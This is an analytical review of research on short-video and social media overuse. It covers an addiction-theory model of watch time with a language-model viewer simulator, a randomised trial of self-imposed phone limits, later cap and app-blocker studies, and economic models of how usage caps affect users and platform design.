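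### Looking for addiction in viewing records

Both of these models begin with assumptions about users. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, begin with viewing records and look for the pattern that economists associate with addiction, in which past consumption makes present consumption more rewarding. (The idea belongs to the tradition of Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who modelled addicts as rational planners.) For each video, they fit the equation

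p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

In this equation, C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale. T is the stock of past watching, a weighted sum of C over the earlier videos in the session. The score p is meant to represent the user's preference for the video. The coefficient a is the initial benefit of watching, b is how quickly the benefit wears off, and w is the strength of addiction. If w is positive, p rises more with additional watching when T is high.

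Xu and colleagues used two datasets, THU and KuaiRec. THU has about 1.02 million interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app. KuaiRec covers 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, almost all of whom had been shown all 3,327 videos in the dataset. The estimated w was positive in both. They report that the addictive effect peaks after 6.7 minutes in THU and 4.9 minutes in KuaiRec, after which users tire and enter a "recovery phase". They found almost no such pattern in data from the shopping site Taobao.

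The positive w suggests that something about short video builds up as people watch, but it's much less clear that this is addiction. Here p is the predicted probability of a click plus the share of the video that the user watched, so it is as ambiguous as any other measure of engagement and does not show how much anyone enjoyed a video. Watch time also appears on both sides of the equation, as C on the right and as part of the completion rate on the left, so some of the fit is automatic. A run of good recommendations could also produce a positive w without any loss of control.

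The stock also reflects little of a user's viewing history. Xu and colleagues set the rate of forgetting at 0.9, which makes the weights shrink tenfold from one video to the next. If a user spends equal time on each video, a single video supplies about 90% of the stock, however long the session. Sessions end after a 60-minute gap and nothing carries over to the next one, so the model can't show habits forming from one day to the next.

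The peaks are harder still to interpret. Xu and colleagues calculate them as a/b, the value of C at which aC − ½bC² is highest. The paper presents 6.7 minutes (a C of about 2.6) as cumulative watching over a session, but C in the published equations refers to one video, so 6.7 minutes is a point in the viewing of a single video. Even on the paper's reading, the woman's ninety-minute evening would consist of seven minutes of addiction and more than eighty of recovery. As support, Xu and colleagues cite a study of video lectures at the Arab Open University, in which students averaged 5.63 minutes per view.

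The paper also concludes that younger users are more prone to addiction. It reports that 35.9% of users with a positive w are young, 34.1% are middle-aged and 30.0% are old. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be each age group's share of the addicted users, and they are weak evidence about risk without the age mix of all users.

A better test of viewing records is to compare them with what users say about themselves. In *Can't Stop Scrolling*, Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues (2025) gave 239 users of a large Chinese short-video platform a questionnaire adapted from a Facebook version of the Bergen scale, and matched the answers to their viewing logs. The questionnaire classed 137 of them as addicted. A model trained on the logs and on users' age and gender agreed with the questionnaire 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for labelling everyone addicted.

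Long daily viewing, especially late at night, was associated with addiction. The number of sessions or days of use was less informative, because some people who opened the app very often did not score as addicted on the questionnaire. The questionnaire, like the Bergen scale, also measures enthusiasm. Still, at 67%, a platform that used only its logs to target limits at people in difficulty would probably make many mistakes.

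### More varied feeds

Xu and colleagues also used their equation to test a more varied feed as a remedy. This limits rewards because the feed shows less of whatever has just hooked the user.

To test it, they built AddictSim, a language model trained to act as a viewer. AddictSim receives a user's recent viewing history, the stock of past watching and a description of the next video, and predicts how long the user will watch. During training it makes several predictions, which are scored using the addiction equation, and training favours those that score above average. Training first uses coefficients for the average user, then each user's own. On the THU data, training reduced the average error for a session from 6.84 to 2.03, measured in summed logarithms of watch time. The best competing method reached 2.28.

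Next, two algorithms reordered the videos in each session to balance the categories and move less popular videos up. AddictSim predicted how long users would watch in the new order, and Xu and colleagues fitted their equation to the predictions. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative.

This is weak evidence that variety helps. The same equation was used to train the simulated viewers and to measure whether they were addicted, and no real person saw the reordered feed. The reordering changed the popularity of the videos as well as their variety, so the viewers may have been getting videos they liked less. Training also rewards AddictSim for choosing the watch time with the highest utility for the user. A viewer simulated this way doesn't represent someone who keeps watching despite wanting to stop, so its viewing can't be compulsive.

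Some evidence from real people is consistent with this. Woolley and Sharif (2022), in *Down a Rabbit Hole*, studied why people who have just consumed similar videos or images choose more of the same. According to the American Marketing Association's *Being Alice* (2023), they found that consuming similar items in a row makes the category come to mind more easily, and people then expect to enjoy it more. Mixing up the feed should weaken that effect. But the finding concerns what people choose next, not how long they watch, so someone who loses interest in cat videos may still watch cooking videos for an hour.

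The viewing logs are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues extended their labels to 10,111 users and found that those labelled as addicted had watched a smaller share of the broad categories than other users. At the finest level, such as individual sports teams, the two groups were similar. A second measure, which counted how many users fell below the median for variety, gave the opposite result for the broadest categories. The labelling model also used the number of categories as an input, so the comparison is partly circular.

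Variety could even make a feed harder to leave. Xu and colleagues say in their conclusion that similar content is a main cause of fatigue, and they suggest that platforms could use AddictSim to schedule content for adults to keep them coming back without burning out. If similar content tires people, a varied feed removes one reason to stop. Whether variety counts as limiting rewards therefore depends on how users respond, which a platform would have to measure in a trial.

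### When researchers decide what is addictive

*Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) describes the main strength of simulation as the ability to change one thing and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible with data from a live platform. When Livella and colleagues compared separate and joint training, they kept the users, the content and the two goals the same and changed only the flow of feedback between the modules. Their comparison supports the conclusion that a module that rewards disengagement can drive people off the platform if it learns separately from the module that rewards engagement. A company could discover this problem in a simulation before it affected real users.

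Livella and colleagues set most content in advance to be addictive for one population and not for another, so their simulation can't show that social media is addictive, or for how many people. It shows that joint training helps users like these if they exist and content affects them as the simulation assumes. A real recommender would serve unlabelled users of all three kinds, and some content would be compulsive for one person but merely enjoyable for another.

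It is also uncertain whether compulsive users' habits override their plans. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, tested this with 235 TikTok users, of whom 122 said they felt addicted. Participants chose whether to make an effort for time on TikTok, using either the normal version or a degraded one without colour or sound. People acting out of habit should keep making the effort for the degraded version. Those who felt addicted showed no sign of doing so more than the others, and if anything did so less.

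This is only moderate evidence against the habit model. People liked the degraded version much less, yet across the whole sample their general willingness to work for it did not fall, so the measure may not be very sensitive. Participants also had to make a deliberate decision each time, whereas the woman's problem is that she swipes without deciding to.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that a recommender that does well in simulation may not do well with real people, but notes that simulations can catch problems before launch. All three groups have published their code, so others can change the assumptions and see which results still hold. For the paired recommender, an obvious change would be to let some users enjoy long sessions without aftereffects and count how many of them the second module drives away.

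## An experiment with time limits that users set themselves

In 2020 Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested habit formation and self-control in phone users by paying some of them to use certain apps less and giving some a tool for locking themselves out. They recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media, so the advertisements were unlikely to attract mainly people already worried about their use. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app made for the study, which checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers 1,933 people.

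The trial focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the treatments began, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six, out of 333 minutes of total screen time. Forty-two percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by 34%.

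Allcott and colleagues randomised the two treatments independently, so some participants got both, some got one and some got neither. A quarter received the bonus payments and 60% received the tool for setting time limits.

### Paying people to use less

For three weeks, people in the bonus group earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps, up to $150. Since 20 days counted, this came to $2.50 per hour of reduced use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. They apparently valued much of the time they gave up at less than $2.50 an hour.

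After the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Random assignment had made the groups alike on average at the start, so the remaining difference was that the bonus group had recently used the apps less. The gap narrowed gradually, as one would expect if use is habit-forming. If past use had no effect on present demand, the gap should have closed as soon as the payments ended.

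This is habit formation in the broad sense that economists use. People may have felt less of an urge to check their phones, but they may also have lost touch with friends online or found other things to do. Allcott and colleagues mention learning and lapsed connections as possible causes, and the trial can't distinguish these from a weaker urge.

When asked, participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, but they hardly acted on this. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, and someone who took habits into account would have started cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. The model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to the data predicts that such a person would cut their use early by about 16 minutes a day. Participants actually cut it by about 5 minutes, and by only 2 in the second half of the wait. Telling people that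 an app is habit-forming may therefore do little by itself.

### Paying for a restriction

People in the limit group could set a daily limit for each app on their phone, and any change took effect the next day. So the woman with the short-video app could set a limit at breakfast for the following evening, but couldn't raise it once that evening came. Phone Dashboard warned users five minutes and one minute before they reached the limit, then closed the app.

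Another random draw determined how strict the cap was. A fifth of the group could get more time immediately, three-fifths had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for it, and the last fifth couldn't get any. Anyone could also give up the limits permanently, and about 4% did.

Participants didn't have to set limits and earned nothing for doing so, but 89% at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the trial. Use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The reduction was still 19 minutes a day in the final week, so novelty alone doesn't explain it.

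The limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people took extensions. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits, so total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes. Some people may have intended this, for example if they wanted to swap Facebook for a podcast, but a fall in one app's use still overstates the time people get back. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps, and Allcott and colleagues don't know why the two treatments differed.

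Allcott and colleagues measured how much people valued the limits by giving each member of the limit group a list of choices between keeping them for three more weeks and giving them up for a sum of money. The sums ran from $20 down to −$1. Someone who would give up the limits for $5 but not for $4 values them between $4 and $5. A small random group received what they had chosen on one line of the list, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The average value was $4.20. About 58% would give up some money to keep the limits, and 20% would give up more than $10.

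A time limit only removes options. Someone who always follows her own plans can stop at ten o'clock without one, and on some evenings she might have a good reason to continue, so a limit would be useless to her or leave her worse off. Paying for a limit makes sense for someone who expects to make a choice at ten o'clock that she would rather prevent now. Her willingness to pay shows that she values preventing that choice, but it doesn't prove that her earlier preference is the right one.

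One objection is that people sometimes accept commitment devices because they misunderstand them or want to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who valued the limits most also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is good evidence against misunderstanding but weaker evidence against a wish to please, because participants knew throughout that researchers were recording their use.

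Some people may also have undervalued the limits because they didn't foresee their own overuse. In repeated surveys, the control group underestimated its future use of the apps by about 6 minutes a day (4%), even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use.

### From 22 minutes to 48

The trial measured what happened over 12 weeks. To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues used a model in which current use depends partly on past use. In its simpler version, it has two equations:

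x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / k

next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

Here x is hours of use per day and s is the stock of past use, or habit. The parameter ξ is how much the person values the apps for their own sake, and ζ is how much the habit adds to that. Temptation, γ, is the extra pull the person feels in the moment but would not have counted in advance. The price of an hour is p, which is normally zero, and k is how quickly the value of another hour falls as use rises. Finally, ρ is the share of the habit that survives from one three-week period to the next.

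The bonus made each hour of use cost $2.50 in lost earnings, which reduced use by 56 minutes a day. This means k is 2.50 ÷ (56/60), or about 2.68. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks (the average over all 12 weeks was 22 minutes). If the limits removed all temptation, γ is 2.68 × (24.3/60), or about $1.09. This is the hourly charge that would have brought use down to what people would have chosen in advance.

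From the way the bonus effect faded, Allcott and colleagues estimate that ρ is about 0.3 and that each extra minute in the stock adds about 1.15 minutes of use. These two numbers turn 24 minutes into 48. Suppose that temptation disappears for good. Use falls by 24 minutes at once, which shrinks the stock, which reduces use further in the next period:

| Three-week period | Reduction in habit stock (minutes) | Reduction in daily use (minutes) |
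|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 24 |
| Second | 7 | 33 |
| Third | 12 | 38 |
| Fourth | 15 | 41 |
| Long run | 20 | 48 |

Participants used the six apps for 153 minutes a day, so 48 minutes is 31% of the total. This is the basis for the claim that self-control problems cause about a third of social media use.

The trial ran long enough to check the early rows of this table, and the data don't fit them well. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes to about 41, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. Only the 22 minutes was measured; the 48 is an extrapolation that the later weeks of the trial don't support. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, yet people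 often extended them.

Participants varied widely around the average. Allcott and colleagues estimate in their June 2026 policy brief that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. They inferred this from how strict the participants' chosen limits were. A heavy user who saw no problem, and so set no limits, would look like someone with almost no overuse. The estimates may therefore miss some of the vulnerable users who most need help.

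### What overuse costs, and what the apps are worth

Both treatments reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. Their effects on general well-being were small. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which Allcott and colleagues put at roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

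Even the result for the bonus is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.026 to 0.09 when Allcott and colleagues correct for having tested several outcomes. More encouragingly, both treatments improved a combined index of the survey results two to three times as much for people who started with more signs of addiction as for those with fewer. The same was true of people who started with more interest in restricting their use.

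The model also gives the cost of overuse in dollars. Compared with another use of the time, the loss rises from almost nothing in the first unwanted minute of the day to a rate of $1.09 an hour in the last, and averages half of that. Over 24.3 unwanted minutes a day, it comes to about $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people would forgo to keep the limits, although the two figures come from different choices.

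The loss adds up to about $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American social media users. But Allcott and colleagues also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. The loss from overusing all six apps is less than half the low estimate for one platform. On these numbers, a ban for adults would destroy far more value than it saved, while a good limit would remove only the use that people regret.

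Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The $4.62 leaves out any effects that accumulate over time. After a year of lighter use, for example, people might feel calmer or might miss their friends. The surplus may be inflated, since people value a platform partly because everyone else is on it. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others which found that social media's net benefit is negative once it includes the harm to people who don't use it.

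### How far the results extend

The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and they were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to be more like the American adult population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased. The main effects were similar among participants under 30, but the trial included nobody under 18.

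The trial also took place in the first months of the pandemic, and 88% of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. That probably matters less than it seems, because their answers about how much they wanted to cut back were similar for 2019 and 2020. A more serious problem is that short video has since spread across the major platforms. The trial didn't include TikTok, so it never tested a feed like the woman's.

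The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use. Before the trial, only 5% of the people surveyed were using an app to limit their phone use, and Allcott and colleagues excluded them. The 89% figure is therefore the share of people who set limits when they were given the tool and helped to use it. Far fewer would probably find the same tool in a settings menu.

### Later trials of caps and app blockers

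Simply asking people to keep to a cap works badly. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada. The first three involved 644 iPhone users under 30, and most of the groups with a cap were asked to limit their social media use to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Of 346 people with a cap who supplied later data, only 10% kept to it for even one week. In the fourth, the researchers raised the cap to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of those asked to cut back did not meet the target on any of the 21 days.

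None of these caps improved well-being, but most people had barely reduced their use. According to Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, participants asked to keep to 30 minutes cut their daily use by roughly 12 to 29 minutes, from nearly three hours. The limits in the American trial achieved about the same reduction, and their effect on well-being was also insignificant. Larger cuts may do more. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* reports on a trial with distressed participants, 219 of whom completed it. Those with a one-hour cap cut their use by half, or 78 minutes a day, and became less lonely. Distressed people may have been more motivated to comply, and may also have had more to gain.

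Optional limits can increase use. Medical Xpress' *Want to spend less time online?* (2021) reports on experiments by Jordan Etkin, Shalena Srna and Jackie Silverman, in which people with optional limits spent more time online than people without limits, possibly because people treat a limit as an allowance to use up. *Are screen time limits backfiring?* reports that very low limits, such as 10 to 40 seconds in a five-minute task, did reduce use. A brief task with an optional limit is better evidence about reminders than about software that closes an app.

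Earlier research cited in *SwitchTube* (2026) found that firmer tools generally reduce screen time more, and Apple's built-in limits are easy to ignore. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) notes that lockouts work better than notifications but that users often find rigid restrictions frustrating. It also cites a field experiment with one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens. Over six weeks, 280 participants opened their target apps 57% less.

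The most useful later trial for this question covers the age group that Allcott and colleagues left out. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) followed 269 adolescents aged 13 to 17, who used a version of one sec for two weeks of plain tracking and then four weeks with one of three interventions:

| Group | What happened when they opened a social media app | Change in daily use |
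|---|---|---|
| Planning | They chose how long to stay, up to 45 minutes. To continue after that, they had to do a small task and set a new time. | −31% |
| Waiting | They waited six seconds, then confirmed that they wanted to go in. | −36% |
| Reflection | Every fifth time, they answered two questions about why they were opening it and how they felt. | Little change |

The planning group set their own soft caps on each session. Those who scored high on social media addiction cut their use by 38%, compared with 23% for those who scored low. The six-second wait set no time limit, but it reduced use at least as much.

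The Danish trial had no untreated group, so the percentages compare each group with its own first two weeks. The reflection group offers a partial check, because its members had the same tracking and their use hardly changed. A bigger uncertainty is where the time went, because the app recorded only the social media apps that participants had linked to it on their phones and would have missed a move to a laptop. Participants' satisfaction with social media didn't fall, but their well-being and sense of control didn't improve.

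*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Wellspent, an app that lets people tailor its restrictions to their own goals. Users spent about 29 fewer minutes a day on their most problematic app. Their perceived problematic smartphone use fell, but their problematic social media use did not fall significantly. The study team included someone from the company that makes Wellspent.

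The type of cap matters as well as its firmness. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study for the British government, is based on interviews with 309 teenagers and their parents before and after a month in which most of the families tried one of three restrictions. Compliance was lowest with a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, partly because it cut off conversations with friends. Families found a curfew from 9pm to 7am the easiest to enforce and were the most willing to keep it, although many teenagers just scrolled earlier or later instead. The study relied on families' own reports and some families switched groups, so it is better evidence of which restrictions families will tolerate than of how much a restriction reduces use.

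### Policy conclusions in 2026

Allcott and colleagues recommend policies that help people act on their own long-run preferences. Governments could require platforms and phone makers to build in better limits, to prompt users regularly to consider setting them, and to provide default limits that users could change or switch off. Because overuse varies so much from person to person, Allcott and colleagues think tools people choose for themselves suit the problem better than a uniform rule.

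They are also studying how difficult a limit should be to override, using the randomly varied waiting times in their original trial. People may abandon the tool if they can't relax a limit, but a limit they can dismiss with a tap does little. Making them wait for extra time might avoid both problems. If temptation passes quickly, a person who has to wait five minutes will make a choice closer to the one she would have made earlier in the day, and she can still get in if a friend needs an answer. The Danish results for the six-second wait are consistent with this, although that wait came at the start of a session rather than the end.

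Allcott and colleagues expect commitment devices to work less well for adolescents, because young people may not yet have a settled view of how much social media is good for them and may not ask for limits. The Danish planning group reduced its use, but the app made members choose a time at every session. That result supports requiring teenagers to choose a time more than it supports offering an optional tool they have to find. The brief also discusses parental controls and school phone restrictions, and says it is unclear whether young people are better off with no social media than with unregulated use.

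Governments could instead prohibit features that worsen self-control problems, or make companies liable for them. To distinguish these features from ones people simply enjoy, Allcott and colleagues propose classing a feature as addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. Autoplay, for example, would count as addictive if most users asked in the morning to have it off that evening but let it run whenever it was on. Researchers would need platform data to apply this test widely, and the brief recommends giving independent researchers access.

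## Economic models of limits imposed from outside

Participants in the American trial chose their own limits. A government that imposes a cap also restricts people who never asked for one. Whether the cap helps them depends on why they use the product so much, a question economists have disagreed about since the 1980s, mostly in relation to cigarettes and drugs. A cap may also lead companies to change the product, which can matter as much to users as the minutes they lose.

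### Rational addicts and addicts who make mistakes

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) describes an addict who follows a consistent plan to get the most out of life. She knows that what she consumes today will make her want more later and, if the addiction is harmful, leave her worse off. She adds the dollar value of this future harm to the price. If a cigarette costs 50 cents and she values the future harm at $2, she smokes it only if it is worth at least $2.50 to her.

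Such a person gains nothing from a cap. It makes no difference if she planned to consume less than it allows, and otherwise it forces her off the plan she thought best. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but they argue that unhappiness, for instance after a divorce, often started the addiction. They write that addicts "would be even more unhappy if they were prevented from consuming". They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs.

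Smokers do seem to look ahead. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), studied the months between when an American state passed a cigarette tax increase and when it took effect. Birth records, which include how much the mother smokes, show that smoking fell before the price changed.

But people can look ahead and still not follow their plans. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Gruber and Köszegi therefore keep most of Becker and Murphy's model and add present bias. Their smoker gives everything after the current month only 90% of the weight she would have given it in advance. She harms her later self much as a polluter harms the neighbours, and Gruber and Köszegi call this harm an "internality".

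Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life expectancy. If she ignores a tenth of that cost, they put the best tax at $1 a pack or more. The best tax is lower than the roughly $3 she ignores because a smoker who knows her own weakness already holds back a little. The calculation assumes that her long-run preferences are the ones that count. Allcott and colleagues used similar reasoning to calculate a charge of $1.09 an hour for phone apps.

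Gruber and Köszegi also explain why people might need a government for this when companies could sell them self-control. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would have a reason to sell the antidote.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argue that addicts make mistakes of a more drastic kind. Their *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) assumes that addicts often consume by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they know this and try to manage it. A recovering addict might avoid the street where she used to buy drugs, or check into a locked clinic. Bernheim and Rangel's *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) points to the high failure rate among people who try to quit. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to,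 but only 4.7% lasted more than three months.

Taxes are less attractive under this theory, because if a cue leads someone to consume whatever the price, a tax takes her money without preventing the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel warn that "sin taxes" can therefore be counterproductive, and they prefer policies that make self-control easier or remove cues, such as restrictions on advertising. The closest equivalent to advertising on a phone is probably the push notification, although turning notifications off did not change how people used their phones in the experiment described earlier. A hard cap has an advantage over both taxes and the removal of cues, because it still works when the user has stopped weighing costs and benefits.

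### A cap on what a triggered person can consume

Gao (2024), in *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods*, adds a quantity limit to Bernheim and Rangel's theory. Gao mainly has alcohol and cannabis in mind, so the results apply to feeds only by analogy. In each period, the person either exposes herself to the product or pays to stay away from it, which Gao calls rehabilitation. If she exposes herself, she calmly chooses an amount q, up to the legal limit Q, but a cue may push her into a "hot" state in which she consumes the full Q.

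The chance of this depends on her addictive state s, which builds up with use:

next period's s = λ × s + amount consumed

Here λ is the share of the addictive state that lasts into the next period.

Gao's main result concerns the amount that would be best for her today if she ignored the future. Call it the ideal amount. If addiction makes her worse off, and consuming more than the ideal amount is unpleasant even today, then tightening the limit can't hurt her as long as it stays at or above the ideal amount. When calm, she would never choose more than that anyway. When a cue triggers her, she consumes less of what she doesn't want, and she starts the next period less addicted. (Proposition 1 in the paper, as printed, has her welfare increasing in Q, which would mean that looser limits are better. The proof, the discussion and the numerical results all show that the reverse is meant.)

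In Gao's numerical example, consuming q gives a utility of 9q − q², after subtracting the price. The ideal amount is 4.5, which gives 20.25. The share λ is 0.8, so someone who always consumes the maximum approaches an addictive state of Q/(1 − 0.8), or 5Q. The chance of a trigger is √s/15. These formulas give the following results for someone in the worst possible state under each limit, assuming that she consumes 4.5 when calm:

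| Limit Q | Utility from consuming Q | Highest addictive state | Chance of a trigger in that state | Expected utility from consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −90 | 75 | 58% | −43 |
| 10 | −10 | 50 | 47% | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 40 | 42% | 15 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 22.5 | 32% | 20.25 |

Most of the gain comes from preventing the worst binges. Lowering the limit from 15 to 10 raises expected utility by 49, while lowering it from 8 to 4.5 raises it by only about 5. A fairly loose cap can therefore provide much of the protection if harm grows as quickly with consumption as it does here.

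A cap slightly below 4.5 might do even better, because consuming 4.4 gives her 20.24 today, only 0.01 less than consuming 4.5, and leaves her slightly less addicted tomorrow. Gao leaves finding the best limit to further research.

People also differ in their ideal amounts, so a limit is guaranteed to hurt no one only if it is at or above the highest ideal amount in the population. If someone else's ideal is 9, the lowest limit certain to hurt neither person is 9. Under that limit, the first person's binges are worth 0 to her instead of 20.25.

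The model assumes that a triggered person obeys the limit. Gao acknowledges that people might not, since police still arrest people for carrying more cannabis than the law allows. On a phone, someone who reaches the limit on one app can open another, as many participants in the American trial did. The guarantee is much more convincing if the limit covers everything a triggered person might turn to.

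### Why a cap can increase voluntary use

Gao gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who avoids bars because he is afraid of losing control and ending up in hospital. If a law then forbids bartenders to serve drunk customers, he may decide that a bar is safe enough and go in, because the law now provides some of the protection that his own caution did.

More precisely, the calm choice of q rises when Q falls if the tighter limit makes an increase in addiction less costly. Suppose that the person in the numerical example has an addictive state of 36, so a cue triggers her 40% of the time. Under a limit of 10 she is cautious and chooses only 2 when calm, and under a limit of 8 she relaxes and chooses 3.5. (These two calm choices are invented.) Her average consumption is then

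- limit of 10: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2
- limit of 8: 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.3

She consumes slightly more under the stricter limit, but her expected utility from consumption rises from 4.4 to about 14.8 because she enjoys the calm days more and the binges are less harmful. A regulator who judged the stricter limit by total use would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

In Gao's numerical results, cutting the limit from 10 to 9 and then to 8 raises the amount the person calmly chooses in every addictive state. Cutting it from 15 to 11 makes the person willing to consume in more states but reduces the amount. Gao attributes this partly to a "last hurrah", in which a person about to enter rehabilitation indulges one last time because the problem will be solved tomorrow anyway. Gao also proves that under a strict enough limit, the person never chooses rehabilitation.

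A seller might therefore welcome a limit that reassures people who would otherwise have stayed away, because these extra customers could bring in more revenue than the seller loses from smaller binges. That could make a limit easier to introduce, but it also means that a company's support for one is not evidence that total use will fall.

### How a cap can change the product

Unlike Gao, who takes the product as given, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) ask in *Addictive Platforms* how a platform designs its service when a regulator limits the time people can spend on it. They call this limit a digital curfew.

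In this model, a platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once a user has joined, she has a stronger incentive to spend each further minute on it. One interpretation is habit. A user who has grown used to a service needs more of it to get the same satisfaction, so she is worse off overall but has more reason to continue. The platform is free and earns money in proportion to the time she spends on it. She knows how addictive each service is before she joins.

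Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with simple formulas. Multiplied by 100, and with time measured in hours, they are

satisfaction = 100 × (1 − e^−(a − d))

cost of her time = 50 × a

where a is the time she spends and d is addictiveness. If d is 0.3, the first 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, only bring her satisfaction up to zero. She keeps going until another hour at the current rate would be worth no more than the 50 it costs her, which happens when a − d reaches 0.69 hours, or 42 minutes. Her total time is therefore d plus 42 minutes, and her net utility is 15.3 − 50d.

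Without a cap, each extra minute of addictiveness, d, adds a minute of use on a platform with no competitors. The platform therefore raises d to 18 minutes, the highest level at which the user is still willing to join. She spends an hour on the service and gains nothing from it overall.

Suppose a regulator caps use at 42 minutes. She would spend 42 minutes even if the service were not addictive, so the platform can't gain time by making it addictive. It sets d to zero, and her net utility rises from 0 to 15.3. This gain comes entirely from the change in the product. If the platform had left d at 18 minutes, 42 minutes of use would have given her a satisfaction of 32 and a disutility of about 35, and she would have been better off deleting the app.

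A stricter cap would not improve the service further, since d can't go below zero. At 30 minutes her net utility is 14.3, slightly less than at 42, because the cap cuts into time she enjoys. With only one platform, the best cap is therefore the time she would choose to spend on a version with no addictive features.

Under the 42-minute cap, a lone platform earns the same whether d is 0 or somewhat higher, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it then chooses the level that is best for the user. If it chose the worst level for her, the cap would not help her. The assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost something to develop, because the platform then has a reason to leave them out.

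### Rivals competing for scarce time

Competition usually protects customers, and it can here too. A user of two services can drop the worse one and spend more time on the other, so each platform has a reason to keep its service worth joining. But each platform can also take users' time from its rival.

Suppose the 42-minute cap covers two similar platforms together, and neither is addictive. She spends 21 minutes on each. If one platform raises its d by 4 minutes, she shifts time towards it until another minute is worth the same on both, so it gains 2 minutes and the rival loses 2. The rival then does the same, and each platform is back to 21 minutes, but both services are worse. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal.

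The rivals stop raising addictiveness when the user would be just as happy with one platform fewer. Solving for that point in the example gives these results:

| Platforms | Cap on time | Addictiveness d | Time spent | User's net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 18 min | 60 min | 0 |
| One | 60 min | 18 min | 60 min | 0 |
| One | 42 min | 0 min | 42 min | 15.3 |
| Two | None | 18 min each | 120 min | 0 |
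| Two | 60 min in total | 10 min each | 60 min | 7.2 |
| Two | 42 min in total | 5 min each | 42 min | 10.7 |
| Two | 42 min on each | 0 min | 42 min on each | 30.7 |

The user is better off with two platforms than with one if she has 60 minutes available, because she can threaten to leave, but worse off with two if she has only 42, even though they would give her more variety. Ichihashi and Kim prove that this pattern holds in general at the extremes. When time is so scarce that she would use all of it even on a service with no addictive features, a second platform increases addictiveness and makes her worse off. When she has so much time that a single platform would leave her with no net benefit, a second can't make her worse off and may help. Between these extremes, the result depends on the details.

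If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competition makes services more addictive regardless of how much time people have. The platforms would then earn more by agreeing on a maximum level of addictiveness, since each is paying for features that mostly cancel out the other's. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that companies could agree to let users hide "likes" or switch off infinite scroll. This would limit rewards instead of capping use, and would address the cause directly.
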